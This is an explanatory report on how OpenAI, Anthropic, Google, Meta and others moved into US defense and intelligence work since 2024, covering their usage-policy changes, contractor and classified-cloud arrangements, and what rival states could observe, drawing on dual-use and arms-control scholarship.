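# Frontier AI companies' move into defense and national security work since 2024

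## How a rival could tell commercial AI from military AI

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what the systems can do, with no set threshold for size or computing power, so the group changes as the technology improves. These companies built their business mainly on civilian customers, but since January 2024 they have between them dropped or narrowed their rules against military use, partnered with defense contractors and signed contracts with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025).

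Rival governments have to judge, mostly from the outside, how much of American AI is a commercial industry and how much is military capability. Their judgment affects what they build in response, what limits they might accept and, in a war, what they might attack. States faced similar problems with warships, rockets and nuclear reactors, and most of the concepts that people now apply to AI come from scholarship on those cases.

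### Dual use in a general-purpose model

A technology is dual use when it has both civilian and military applications. Almost every technology is dual use to some degree, but foundation models take unusually little work to move from one use to the other. These are large models that developers train on very broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) gives several examples. A model trained to assist with medical diagnosis could help with battlefield triage, and one that handles customer support could analyze intelligence. Fine-tuning, a second and much cheaper round of training on narrower data, can adapt a model to commercial logistics or military supply.

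*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, uses a typical definition of "military AI", which covers any AI-enabled system developed for the military or deployed by it. Under this definition, an ordinary commercial model becomes military AI when an army starts using it, even if the model hasn't changed.

### The security dilemma

Such ambiguity can be dangerous because of what international relations scholars call the security dilemma. No world government can enforce agreements between states, so each state looks after its own safety. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, pointed out that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also raid another country's coast or cut off its trade and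 colonies, whatever the British intended.

Jervis argued that the strength of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage, and on whether the weapons and policies that protect a state also equip it to attack. He thought that an advantage for the defense only eases the dilemma, while a clear difference between offensive and defensive postures comes close to abolishing it. Given that difference, and as long as defense is at least as strong as offense, states that are content with the status quo can recognize one another. They also get warning of aggression, because an aggressor has to build and deploy offensive weapons first, and a ban on those weapons is an obvious treaty for them to sign. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and the two postures look alike, and Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 came close to this.

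Jervis reports a dispute from the disarmament talks between the world wars over whether offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga held that a weapon is offensive or defensive depending on which end of it you are looking at. Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, answered that some weapons clearly belong in one category or the other, even if no fine line separates the two. Jervis largely agrees with Simon but concedes that naval and tactical air forces are hard to classify and that the same tank can lead an invasion or stop one.

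Jervis observed that new transport links alarm a neighbor more when they have no commercial value, because only military reasons can then explain them. Nearly every large data center has a plausible commercial purpose, which may be the real reason for building it or a cover for military use.

Hickey argues that with AI, a rival has to ask whether a technology is civilian or military before asking Jervis's question, whether it is offensive or defensive. It makes little sense to ask whether a stock of advanced chips is offensive or defensive before knowing whether it serves a military purpose. This seems right, but a rival who identifies military AI must still judge how dangerous it is, since some military AI, such as a model that schedules an army's truck repairs, poses little threat.

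### Detection and disclosure

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, gives the fullest account of how to tell civilian technology from military technology. It replaces the yes-or-no label "dual use" with two dimensions.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical characteristics, whether its military and civilian versions are developed separately, where and how a state deploys them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Integration is how widely and deeply a technology is used in both the armed forces and the civilian economy. It is greater when the technology has more uses and when each additional unit costs less.

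The two dimensions matter because an arms control agreement has to reveal enough to expose cheating without endangering the state under inspection. When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, the other side needs better intelligence or more intrusive inspections. When the technology is highly integrated, the same inspections reveal more. Vaynman and Volpe use the example of a civilian drone factory. Inspectors checking that it made no armed drones would also learn about commercially valuable designs and about the country's capacity to produce other military drones, which could help an enemy choose targets.

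| Type of technology | Prediction | Historical case |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | Best prospects for agreement; checking is easy and exposes little | Long-range missiles from about 1970 |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | Modest prospects; states accept intrusive inspections of a narrow activity | Nuclear technology |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | Modest prospects; states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections | Warships |
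| Hard to distinguish, many uses | A "dead zone"; adequate checks would expose too much | Anti-satellite weapons after 1970 |

The missile case shows that military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, Soviet space rockets and military missiles used the same boosters and launch facilities, so the Americans asked to inspect both kinds of site. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch centers, while the missiles had moved into hardened silos. American intelligence could now tell them apart, Washington stopped asking for inspections, and the SALT agreements on strategic arms followed. Other scholars give much of the credit to better reconnaissance satellites. Vaynman and Volpe answer that the 1971 American intelligence estimate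 relied on differences between the rockets.

Civilian and military space technology, by contrast, became harder to tell apart. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had no verification provisions, because American officials believed they could recognize a weapon in orbit. During the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union both developed craft that could maneuver and dock, and a vehicle that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list. The Americans refused but struggled to find a way to prove the shuttle was harmless. The talks failed in 1978–79 and twice more in the 1980s. By 1984 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections risked disclosing too much.

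Civilian and military nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, since one plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. Yet most states accepted international inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this to the technology's isolation, since an inspector in a reactor building learns very little about an army's tanks or aircraft. Ships, by contrast, are everywhere in trade and war, but heavy guns and armor set a battleship apart. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 therefore worked without inspections, relying on what intelligence services could learn about foreign shipyards.

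Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 29 episodes involving 24 technologies. By their own scoring, 23 episodes strongly support it, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. Their sample covers only weapons and the platforms that carry them, leaving out technologies that enable or support weapons, such as microprocessors and communications. A good deal of AI arguably belongs in that excluded group, so their forecast that AI will fall into the dead zone applies the theory beyond the cases that tested it. The reasoning is still plausible. Any indication of a system's purpose would be in its code, and states would hesitate to reveal that code when the rest of their forces and industry use the same technology.

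The dead zone is not necessarily permanent. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would deliberately make military AI recognizable, for instance through distinct hardware, watermarks or special safety protocols. Something similar happened with missiles, where choices about design and deployment created a difference that outsiders could observe. The idea also makes companies' decisions strategically important, which they would not be if the technology alone determined whether a rival could tell military AI from commercial AI.

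### Four points in the life of a model

In *The GPT Dilemma* (July 2024), Hickey, then at OpenAI, applies this framework to foundation models. Because integration is high throughout, Hickey focuses on distinguishability and rates it at four points: inputs, capabilities, use cases and deployment.

Hickey rates the distinguishability of AI's inputs as low for data, very low for algorithms, and low to medium for computing power. A finished model fits into comparatively small files, so its transfer is hard to detect. Computing power rates higher because training a frontier model uses a great deal of electricity and water and gives off heat that sensors can pick up. These signs can reveal training but not much about its purpose. The data for fine-tuning would be more revealing if an outsider could inspect it.

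As models improve, their capabilities become harder to classify as commercial or military. Long-term planning, for example, is useful to both a corporation and a military command. Rivals also face uncertainty because armed forces test their applications in secret, while companies often test civilian ones in the open.

How easily a rival could tell a model's uses apart depends on whether the model works with specialized equipment. Hickey rates military hardware high on this measure. The American Aegis missile defense system, for example, could stop short- and medium-range missiles but would do poorly against longer-range ones, which helped Washington signal that a deployment was meant to defend against Iran and did not threaten Russia. Hickey rates software only medium, because whether a system is civilian or military depends on who uses it. Foundation models also change the evidence itself,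 since they make false information easier to produce and help analysts find patterns in satellite and sensor data. Hickey leaves open which effect will be larger.

Deployment is how institutions put models to work. Military and civilian AI become easier to tell apart if their versions grow more specialized, and harder if civilian progress spills over into military strength. Hickey expresses this spillover as the ratio y/x, where an x percent improvement in civilian capability brings a y percent improvement in military capability. If the ratio is close to 1, the two sectors advance together and an outsider can hardly separate them. In 2024 Hickey judged the ratio to be low, because models were too unreliable for many military tasks and armed forces would have to test them extensively and retrain staff. Time and money can reduce these obstacles, and the Pentagon signed direct contracts with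 the developers just a year later.

### What an outsider can observe

For a rival's intelligence analyst, the easiest place to start judging an American AI company is its usage policy, the published rules on what customers may do with its models. A ban on military use, such as the one OpenAI kept until January 2024, is easy to find but is weak evidence. A company can rewrite its policy overnight, and an outsider cannot check how strictly it enforces the rules. The rules also do little to restrain anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters people can run on their own machines. Hickey notes that such users can also remove the built-in safeguards.

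Customers and partners are better evidence, because a contract involves money and obligations. Hickey contrasts AI developers, which get most of their revenue from civilian customers, with the early chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, which at times earned up to 95 percent of its revenue from the military or NASA. This evidence is incomplete, because classified contracts are hidden and a developer may supply the military through a contractor.

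A separate product version for defense customers is the closest equivalent to the missile silo. It is marked as military, which suggests that the ordinary product is civilian. That inference holds only if the armed forces don't use the ordinary product too.

Hiring is another indication. Job advertisements that require a security clearance, or a run of appointments from the armed forces, show that a relationship exists but not how large it is. Such evidence is more useful alongside other kinds. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) lists hiring, power consumption, satellite imagery, publications and supply-chain movements among the data an analyst could combine to infer a laboratory's schedule or a country's ability to mobilize computing power.

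*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that satellites can spot the construction of data centers, and that infrared images can show when one is in use, but that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other kinds. If so, they are even less likely to distinguish military AI from commercial AI. A rival would also have many sites to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that documents from equipment suppliers could help reveal hidden AI data centers, as could satellite or aerial images, especially when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

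Network traffic offers a rival less evidence. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a training run's outside traffic is modest and irregular, and an operator can eliminate it by cutting the system off from other networks. A closed military network therefore separates military from commercial use of the same model, but it also hides the military use from rivals.

### Company, model, facility, workload

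An outsider can learn from a company's policies, contracts and hiring whether it serves the military. A defense version gives some information about a model, and satellite images give some about a particular data center. Almost nothing visible from outside shows the workload, the computing job a machine is running at a given moment.

A rival would have to assess a company, its data centers and its models separately, because the answer for one does not settle the answer for the others. A company may work for the Pentagon while one of its data centers handles only office software and shopping assistants, and an army may run a downloaded copy of a model whose developer refuses all military business. Daley writes that the same cluster of chips in a single building may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs.

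The distinction also helps in judging the view that no line can be drawn. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) states the strongest form of this view, calling civilian and military AI "identical technologies with different deployment contexts." This is largely correct about the models, but deployment involves customers, buildings and networks, some of which leave traces. The argument that the line has eroded is therefore stronger at some levels than at others.

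A rival needs to know which companies do military work to impose sanctions, and which buildings house that work to choose targets. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states may often be content to let their intelligence services find the other side's military facilities, and so would not need to monitor civilian computing at all. The paper adds that some high-risk military uses may have no easily detectable facility, and speculates about devices that would recognize a military task, such as operating a drone, and lock the chip.

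A treaty that limits the training of advanced models would have to cover what chips are used for. Daley notes that, to verify compliance, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, usage records and network traffic, which could reveal how quickly the other state can mobilize its computing power and which of its facilities support national security work.

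## Company bans on military use and their removal, 2018 to early 2025

In September 2017 Google agreed to supply AI tools for Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze video from surveillance drones, and tried to keep the contract quiet. The protest that followed led Google to renounce work on weapons. By February 2025 Google had withdrawn that promise, OpenAI had deleted a broader ban on military work, and Anthropic had added exceptions for selected government agencies to its rules.

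### Project Maven and Google's 2018 pledges

The Pentagon wanted software that could turn an "enormous volume of data" into usable intelligence. Employees who later objected said Google's part was a customized system that detected vehicles and other objects in wide-area footage and tracked their movements.

Until March 2018, a foreign analyst who relied on Google's public statements would have missed its work on drone footage. The Intercept (2018) obtained internal emails showing that the contract ran through another company, ECS Federal, and that its terms barred any press release without both sides' consent. A member of Google's government sales team warned colleagues that the news "will eventually get out," and it did about six months after the signing.

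After the news broke, Google executives described the deal as only a $9 million contract, although they expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, The Intercept (2018) reported. The company said its technology was for "non-offensive uses only," and Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons.

Some 3,000 employees responded in an open letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which Global News published in full in *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*. They argued that Greene had ruled out only a narrow set of direct uses, and that once the military had the tool, it could easily use it to help with the excluded tasks too. They asked Google to cancel the project and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology."

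The petition had passed 4,000 signatures by June, according to BNN Bloomberg (2018). More than 700 academics backed the protesters in a statement on the Stanford CIS website. The statement cited a report that over a dozen employees had resigned. On June 1 Greene told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The employees had asked for immediate cancellation, so this met their demand only in part. It still had a lasting effect on Google, which became wary of any project for the American defense industry, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon continued the program without Google, and Palantir's Maven Smart System still bears its name.

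Six days after Greene's announcement, Google published its AI Principles. The company promised not to design or deploy weapons, or other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help injure them. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" and technology whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In the same document, it promised to keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue, and to look for more such work.

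The staff had asked for a ban on warfare technology and got a narrower one on weapons. It is unclear whether the new rule would have excluded Maven, because software that labels vehicles in drone footage does not injure anyone by itself, and whether it "directly" helps to do so depends on how closely the labeling must be linked to a strike. Peter Asaro, a media scholar who had co-written an academic letter against Google's military work, called the weapons pledge "really strong." He thought the surveillance pledge was too vague, because norms differ around the world and Google had not said whose would apply, according to Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*.

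A rival government could read Google's 2018 principles as a promise about weapons from a company that openly worked with the military. To check whether Google kept the promise, that government would have to find out how the military used Google's products. Google's criteria for judging projects made this harder. They included whether the company was providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for a customer or developing something custom-made. Google presumably saw custom work as the deepest involvement and the most in need of scrutiny. But an outsider can recognize a tool built for an army more easily than a standard cloud service that an army rents.

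### OpenAI's January 2024 rewrite

OpenAI began with a simpler and wider rule. Until January 10, 2024, its usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm," including "weapons development" and "military and warfare." That day, OpenAI replaced the policy with one that omitted the words "military and warfare," as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* reported the same week. The new policy prohibited using the service to harm oneself or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example.

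OpenAI made no announcement about the military wording and said it rewrote the policy to make it "clearer" and "more readable." The deletion was easy to overlook among the other changes. Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, logged the new version for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms. The entry describes how OpenAI sorted its prohibitions into new lists but does not mention the military.

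When reporters asked about the change, OpenAI cited its work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA had announced its AI Cyber Challenge in 2023 to find software that repairs security flaws automatically. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were helping with the contest, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024). OpenAI told The Washington Times (2024) that it had not been clear whether the old wording on "military" use allowed such projects. Anna Makanju, the company's vice president of global affairs, told Bloomberg that the old rule was "essentially a blanket prohibition on military," and that many people thought it excluded uses they considered desirable. She also mentioned early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans. The bans on developing weapons, destroying property and harming people would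 stay.

The old wording was ambiguous. It listed "military and warfare" among activities with a high risk of physical harm, which hardly describes repairing open-source software. But OpenAI removed the whole phrase, when a short exception for defensive cybersecurity would have resolved the ambiguity.

Critics focused on the military work that OpenAI's new policy could allow. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the policy emphasized flexibility and compliance with the law, while weapons development and warfare are lawful to various extents. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, expected that OpenAI could now support military operations as long as it did not develop weapons in the narrow sense. She called it disingenuous to separate a weapon from the command systems it depends on. OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix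 declined to say whether the new rule against harm covered all military use.

OpenAI's policy rewrite made breaches much harder for a rival to detect. Almost any contract between OpenAI and an army would have looked like a breach of the old policy, and contracts sometimes become public. Since a contract alone no longer suggests a breach, an observer would have to learn what the army actually did with the model. At least on paper, OpenAI had lifted the general prohibition for every country's armed forces, not just those of the United States.

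It is doubtful that the old ban ever restrained anyone much. In March 2023 an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, a Pentagon agency that analyzes maps and satellite images, spoke publicly about using tools like ChatGPT to help its analysts. OpenAI's policy at the time also barred "high risk government decision-making." The Intercept's *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (2023) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, asked how the company would enforce its rules in this case, sent a link to the policy and declined to comment further. In theory OpenAI could demand changes from a customer or suspend the account. Neither of these two Intercept reports mentions OpenAI doing so with a military user, and by January 2024 custom chatbots on OpenAI's own site suggested that service members were already using ChatGPT for paperwork.

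OpenAI was also working with DARPA before it changed the policy. Army Technology quoted a company spokesperson as saying, "We are already working with DARPA." OpenAI may have concluded that the ban did not apply to this work, or started it while unsure. Either way, a foreign analyst who took the policy's text literally would have been wrong about OpenAI's relations with the Pentagon.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered another way around the ban. In October 2023 it presented at a Pentagon training seminar in Los Angeles, as did OpenAI. One of Microsoft's slides suggested using OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E, to create pictures for training battle management systems, the software commanders use to follow a battle and coordinate strikes. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI's DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) revealed the slides six months later. Microsoft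 said this was only a potential use and that it had not begun the work. OpenAI said it had no part in the pitch and no partnerships with defense agencies for the use of ChatGPT or its programming interface. But Microsoft also said that its own policies would apply if the Pentagon used OpenAI's tools through a Microsoft contract. If that is right, OpenAI's ban never covered the Pentagon's most convenient route to its models, and people reading the ban could not have known this.

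The rule on weapons has lasted longer. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force from October of that year, prohibit developing, procuring or using weapons, and now explicitly include conventional weapons. By then OpenAI had a direct contract with the Pentagon, so rivals no longer had any reason to infer from the weapons rule that the company avoided working with the armed forces.

### Anthropic's exceptions for government agencies

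Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) did not list the military among prohibited users, so the company had no ban on military customers to remove. The policy did exclude most law enforcement work, and it prohibited particular activities. Customers could not use Claude, the company's model, to "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons," and businesses could not use it for "battlefield management applications," which the policy listed with facial recognition and predictive policing under covert tracking. The same heading covered gathering information on people in order to track or target them, so an intelligence agency would have run into these limits quickly.

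Anthropic's new *Usage Policy* (2024) took effect on June 6, 2024. It allows the company to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" and to fit the restrictions to each customer's mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judges that the contract's limits and safeguards are adequate to contain potential harm.

Anthropic gave its reasons for the exceptions in *Expanding Access to Claude for Government*, which also announced that two Claude models were available in Amazon's cloud marketplace for American intelligence agencies. The exceptions let carefully selected agencies use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, such as fighting human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomacy to prevent it. Anthropic still banned the use of Claude for disinformation campaigns, the design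 or use of weapons, censorship, and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, the second level on the company's scale of how dangerous a model could be.

The wording of the general policy also changed slightly. The 2024 list forbade customers to produce, modify, design, market or distribute weapons, but dropped the word "utilize" from the 2023 list. The omission may mean nothing, because Anthropic's announcement described the ban as covering the use of weapons and the policy still prohibited facilitating any act of violence, but a foreign government's lawyers would probably notice it. The ban on battlefield management remained and now applied to all users.

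When OpenAI deleted "military and warfare" from its banned uses, it changed the terms for every customer at once, and nobody had to ask for permission. Anthropic kept its prohibitions for ordinary users but reserved the power to decide which agencies could depart from them, for what purpose and with which models. It can tighten or end one customer's exception without rewriting the rules for the rest. Meta also kept its ban but made an exception in November 2024 for American defense users of its open-weight Llama models.

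A company that wants some control over its military customers therefore has good reason to prefer exceptions, but they are less useful to outsiders. After June 2024, Anthropic's public policy no longer showed what a government customer could do, because the terms that applied were in contracts the company did not have to publish. Its announcement described one set of exceptions, but the policy's wording would permit others. Anthropic promised "detections and monitoring" to enforce its rules, but it is uncertain how well those could work on an intelligence agency's closed systems. No outside body had a role in deciding whether the safeguards were adequate.

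A rival state that had read the old policy could reasonably have supposed that Claude was not used for intelligence or targeting. The announcement showed that American intelligence agencies now had access, and that one approved purpose was to watch for military activity. Anthropic meant this use to support diplomacy, but the state being watched would see an opponent using a model to study its forces, and analysis that warns of an attack can also show where the attacker is vulnerable. The British minister and Madariaga had much the same dispute over offensive and defensive weapons.

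The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* still contains the clause on tailored contracts. The clause does not specify how far such a contract may go. This became a public question in 2026, when Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon permission for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

### Google withdraws its pledges

In July 2024, six years after Google adopted its principles, a person with an Israel Defense Forces email address asked Google's cloud division for help making its Gemini model more reliable at identifying drones, armored vehicles and soldiers in aerial video. The name on the request matched an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company. Google's staff made suggestions and ran internal tests. The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026) made the episode public, drawing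 on a former employee's complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The complaint alleges that CloudEx was a military contractor and that Google had broken its pledges on weapons and surveillance.

Google denies this. It says it answered a general question with standard help-desk information, and that the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI products, too little for any meaningful use. The Washington Post noted that one of Google's services tracks objects in video for 15 cents a minute after the first 1,000 minutes. At that price, $200 buys about 22 hours of footage, a small amount for an army but enough for a trial, although Gemini's prices may have been different. Google's defense also relies on the account's small size, but the 2018 pledges made no exception for small customers.

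The allegation remains unproven. According to the former employee, Google put many projects through a "robust" internal ethics review but in practice made an exception for Israel. Employees had been a more visible check on Google's military work than this review, but their position had weakened since 2018. In April 2024 Google fired more than 50 workers after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government, according to a group that represents them.

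On February 4, 2025, Google removed its list of applications it would not pursue, including its pledges on weapons and surveillance. Its new principles exclude no application by name. Google instead promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms," in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, as Jersey Evening Post (2025) reported. It kept some of the 2018 text in a milder form, and would still weigh whether benefits substantially outweigh risks and whether a project needed custom development or relied on widely available technology.

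James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, explained the change in a Google blog post, *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a specialist research topic into a technology almost as widespread as mobile phones, and that governments and standards bodies had since published common frameworks that companies could follow. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to cooperate on AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security."

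The argument about competition supports helping democratic governments with defense. It is a much weaker reason for Google to withdraw its promise about surveillance that violates international norms, since a democracy can compete without such surveillance. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, objected in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google had replaced a commitment with vague language that could permit military weapons and surveillance. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, in *Google has made a dangerous U-turn on military artificial intelligence*, counted the lost pledge among the company's most important ethical positions. Khlaaf's point about OpenAI also applies to Google. International law permits most weapons, so a company can promise to respect it and still enter the arms business.

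A foreign reader of the 2018 principles could at least conclude that Google would be embarrassed if caught working on weapons. The 2025 principles no longer supported even that conclusion. The blog post was more informative than the deletion, because in it two senior executives named national security as a purpose of the company's cooperation with democratic governments. A rival has reason to take the withdrawal of a ban more seriously than the original ban. A company with no military business gives up little by publishing a ban, but withdrawing one in public angers employees and attracts bad press, so a company is unlikely to do it unless it wants to be free to take the work. In February 2025 a rival could infer that Google wanted this freedom, but the new principles did not indicate whether the company was already using it.

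## Military access through contractors and cloud providers, 2024 and 2025

Google had held a share in a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract for two years when it withdrew its pledges in February 2025. By then, Microsoft had permission to offer OpenAI's models on American classified networks, and the software company Palantir was offering Anthropic's models there. The Pentagon first awarded OpenAI and Anthropic large contracts of their own in mid-2025.

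### The Pentagon's cloud contract

In December 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract that lets any part of the armed forces rent commercial computing. Lopez (2022) reported in *Department Names Vendors to Provide Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability* that the contract covers unclassified, secret and top secret work, and serves users from offices in the United States to ships and remote islands. Military customers can buy directly from the four companies rather than through a reseller.

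The JWCC contract's $9 billion value is a ceiling. The Pentagon committed no money at the outset and pays for each order separately, according to CRN's *AWS, Google, Microsoft, Oracle Winners In Pentagon JWCC Contract*. Officials have since reported more than $3.9 billion in orders, according to MeriTalk's *JWCC Next*. Under the Pentagon's Impact Level system, cloud environments at levels 4 and 5 hold sensitive unclassified data, and those at level 6 hold secret data. Most of the contract's work runs at levels 5 and 6, according to AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud*, and the contract pushed the cloud companies to build classified environments that their commercial customers had not needed.

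These environments existed before any frontier AI company dropped its ban on military use, so a model's developer did not have to build a secure network or learn how to sell to the Pentagon. Outsiders can easily find the names of the four suppliers and the contract's ceiling, and the armed forces publicize some orders, as the Navy did in June 2026. But an order for cloud capacity does not necessarily reveal whether the military will use it for payroll software or for targeting.

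### OpenAI's models in Microsoft's classified clouds

Government officials have to authorize a service before anyone can use it in a classified cloud. Azure OpenAI Service offers OpenAI's models to customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud. It received approval for levels 4 and 5 in September 2024, for top secret work in January 2025 and for level 6 in early February 2025, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025).

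Palantir, an integrator (a contractor that builds other companies' models into military systems), had signed up with Microsoft in August 2024, before the classified approvals came through. It planned to use GPT-4 and other models in Microsoft's secret and top secret clouds for tasks including logistics, contracting, and "prioritization and action planning." Scale AI, another Microsoft partner, won a Pentagon contract for software to help American commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe draft operations plans and orders.

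A foreign analyst could learn from Microsoft's announcements which service the government had approved and for what level of secrecy. The announcements also suggested that there was no separate military model. Microsoft (2025) promised agencies working at top secret level "the same best-in-class AI capabilities available to commercial customers." Government data is supposed to stay on the government's side, and according to C# Corner's *Microsoft Advances AI Capabilities in Azure for U.S. Government*, Microsoft does not train commercial models on customer data from its secret and top secret clouds. The military can therefore receive improvements to the commercial product without leaving traces of its own work in it.

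### Claude on a classified network

On November 7, 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services (Amazon's cloud business) announced that American intelligence and defense agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's software. An analyst might, for example, ask for a summary of several hundred intercepted messages.

1. The analyst types the request into Palantir's AI Platform, which connects models to an organization's data.
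2. The platform gathers the relevant messages and combines them with the analyst's instructions.
3. It sends this text to a copy of Claude, which the agency reaches through Amazon SageMaker, a service for running AI models. The copy runs in a Palantir environment with level 6 accreditation, on Amazon's infrastructure.
4. Claude generates a summary, and the platform shows it to the analyst or feeds it into the next task.

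The analyst does not need to open an account with Anthropic or visit its website. Anthropic also benefits, because few companies hold level 6 accreditation and Palantir and Amazon both do. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) observed that companies that have mastered the government's contracting rules have an advantage.

It is unclear how much of this use Anthropic can see. Requests made through Anthropic's own service arrive on systems the company controls, so it can check them for breaches of its rules. On the classified route, requests pass between Palantir's software and a copy of Claude in a closed environment, so they may not reach Anthropic. The partners did not say in their announcement whether Anthropic receives records of requests, or even a count. Anthropic does know which models it supplied and on what terms, and it may be able to estimate from payments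 how heavily agencies use them.

Anthropic can also train Claude to refuse certain requests, and that training stays with the model wherever it runs. But Claude can only respond to what is in the request. A request to summarize messages may be worded the same whether the analyst is writing a background paper or choosing a target.

Palantir broadly described the partnership's purpose as processing large amounts of data, finding patterns, reviewing documents and helping officials decide quickly "while preserving their decision-making authorities." The announcement lists no forbidden uses, though Anthropic's exceptions for government customers, published that June, still prohibited designing or using weapons. To show that the product worked, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, cited an insurer that had used 78 AI agents built on Palantir's platform and Claude to cut an underwriting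 process from two weeks to three hours. Sankar said Palantir was now giving the government "this same asymmetric AI advantage."

A rival could learn from the announcement which models were on the network, whose software surrounded them and how secret the data was, but not which operations the models supported. Reports of Claude's use in Venezuela and Iran came only in 2026. After the announcement, Anthropic also said it had custom-built a separate line, Claude Gov, for national security customers. Agencies had been using the ordinary Claude models on classified networks since 2024.

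### Drone defense and headsets

The weapons maker Anduril signed up two other frontier AI companies for narrower projects involving Lattice, its software for gathering data from many sensors and commanding military systems.

OpenAI and Anduril announced a partnership on defense against drones on December 4, 2024. They would "explore" how OpenAI's models could combine urgent data, reduce the burden on operators and help them understand their surroundings, according to Anduril's press release, republished by ASDNews as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024). The models would train on Anduril's records of drone threats and operations. The release includes no price or delivery date, and it describes limits only vaguely, as "robust oversight" and protocols that emphasize trust and accountability.

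In Jervis's terms, this is about as defensive as military AI gets, since the stated aim is to protect American and allied troops from attack. The scope is a little wider than the headline, because the release also lists crewed aircraft among the threats and the systems are meant to "detect, assess and respond". Responding to a drone often means shooting it down, while OpenAI's usage policy barred customers from using its products to develop weapons or destroy property. OpenAI could answer that its models only inform the people who decide whether to fire, but an outsider would need to see inside Lattice to check this.

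The drone data would identify the model as military, but the model would be built into a contractor's product, so a rival might notice only that American air defenses had improved.

On May 29, 2025, Anduril and Meta announced a hardware partnership to build headsets that overlay digital information on a soldier's view and help the wearer control autonomous machines on the battlefield. The stated scope therefore includes combat, and ASDNews' *Anduril and Meta Team Up to Transform XR for the American Military* (2025), a reprinted Anduril release, contains no restrictions on use. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Teams Up With Anduril to Make AI-Powered Military Products* (2025) described one planned product as an AI-powered helmet. The companies had already submitted a joint proposal for the next stage of an Army headset program, whose original contract Anduril had taken over from Microsoft.

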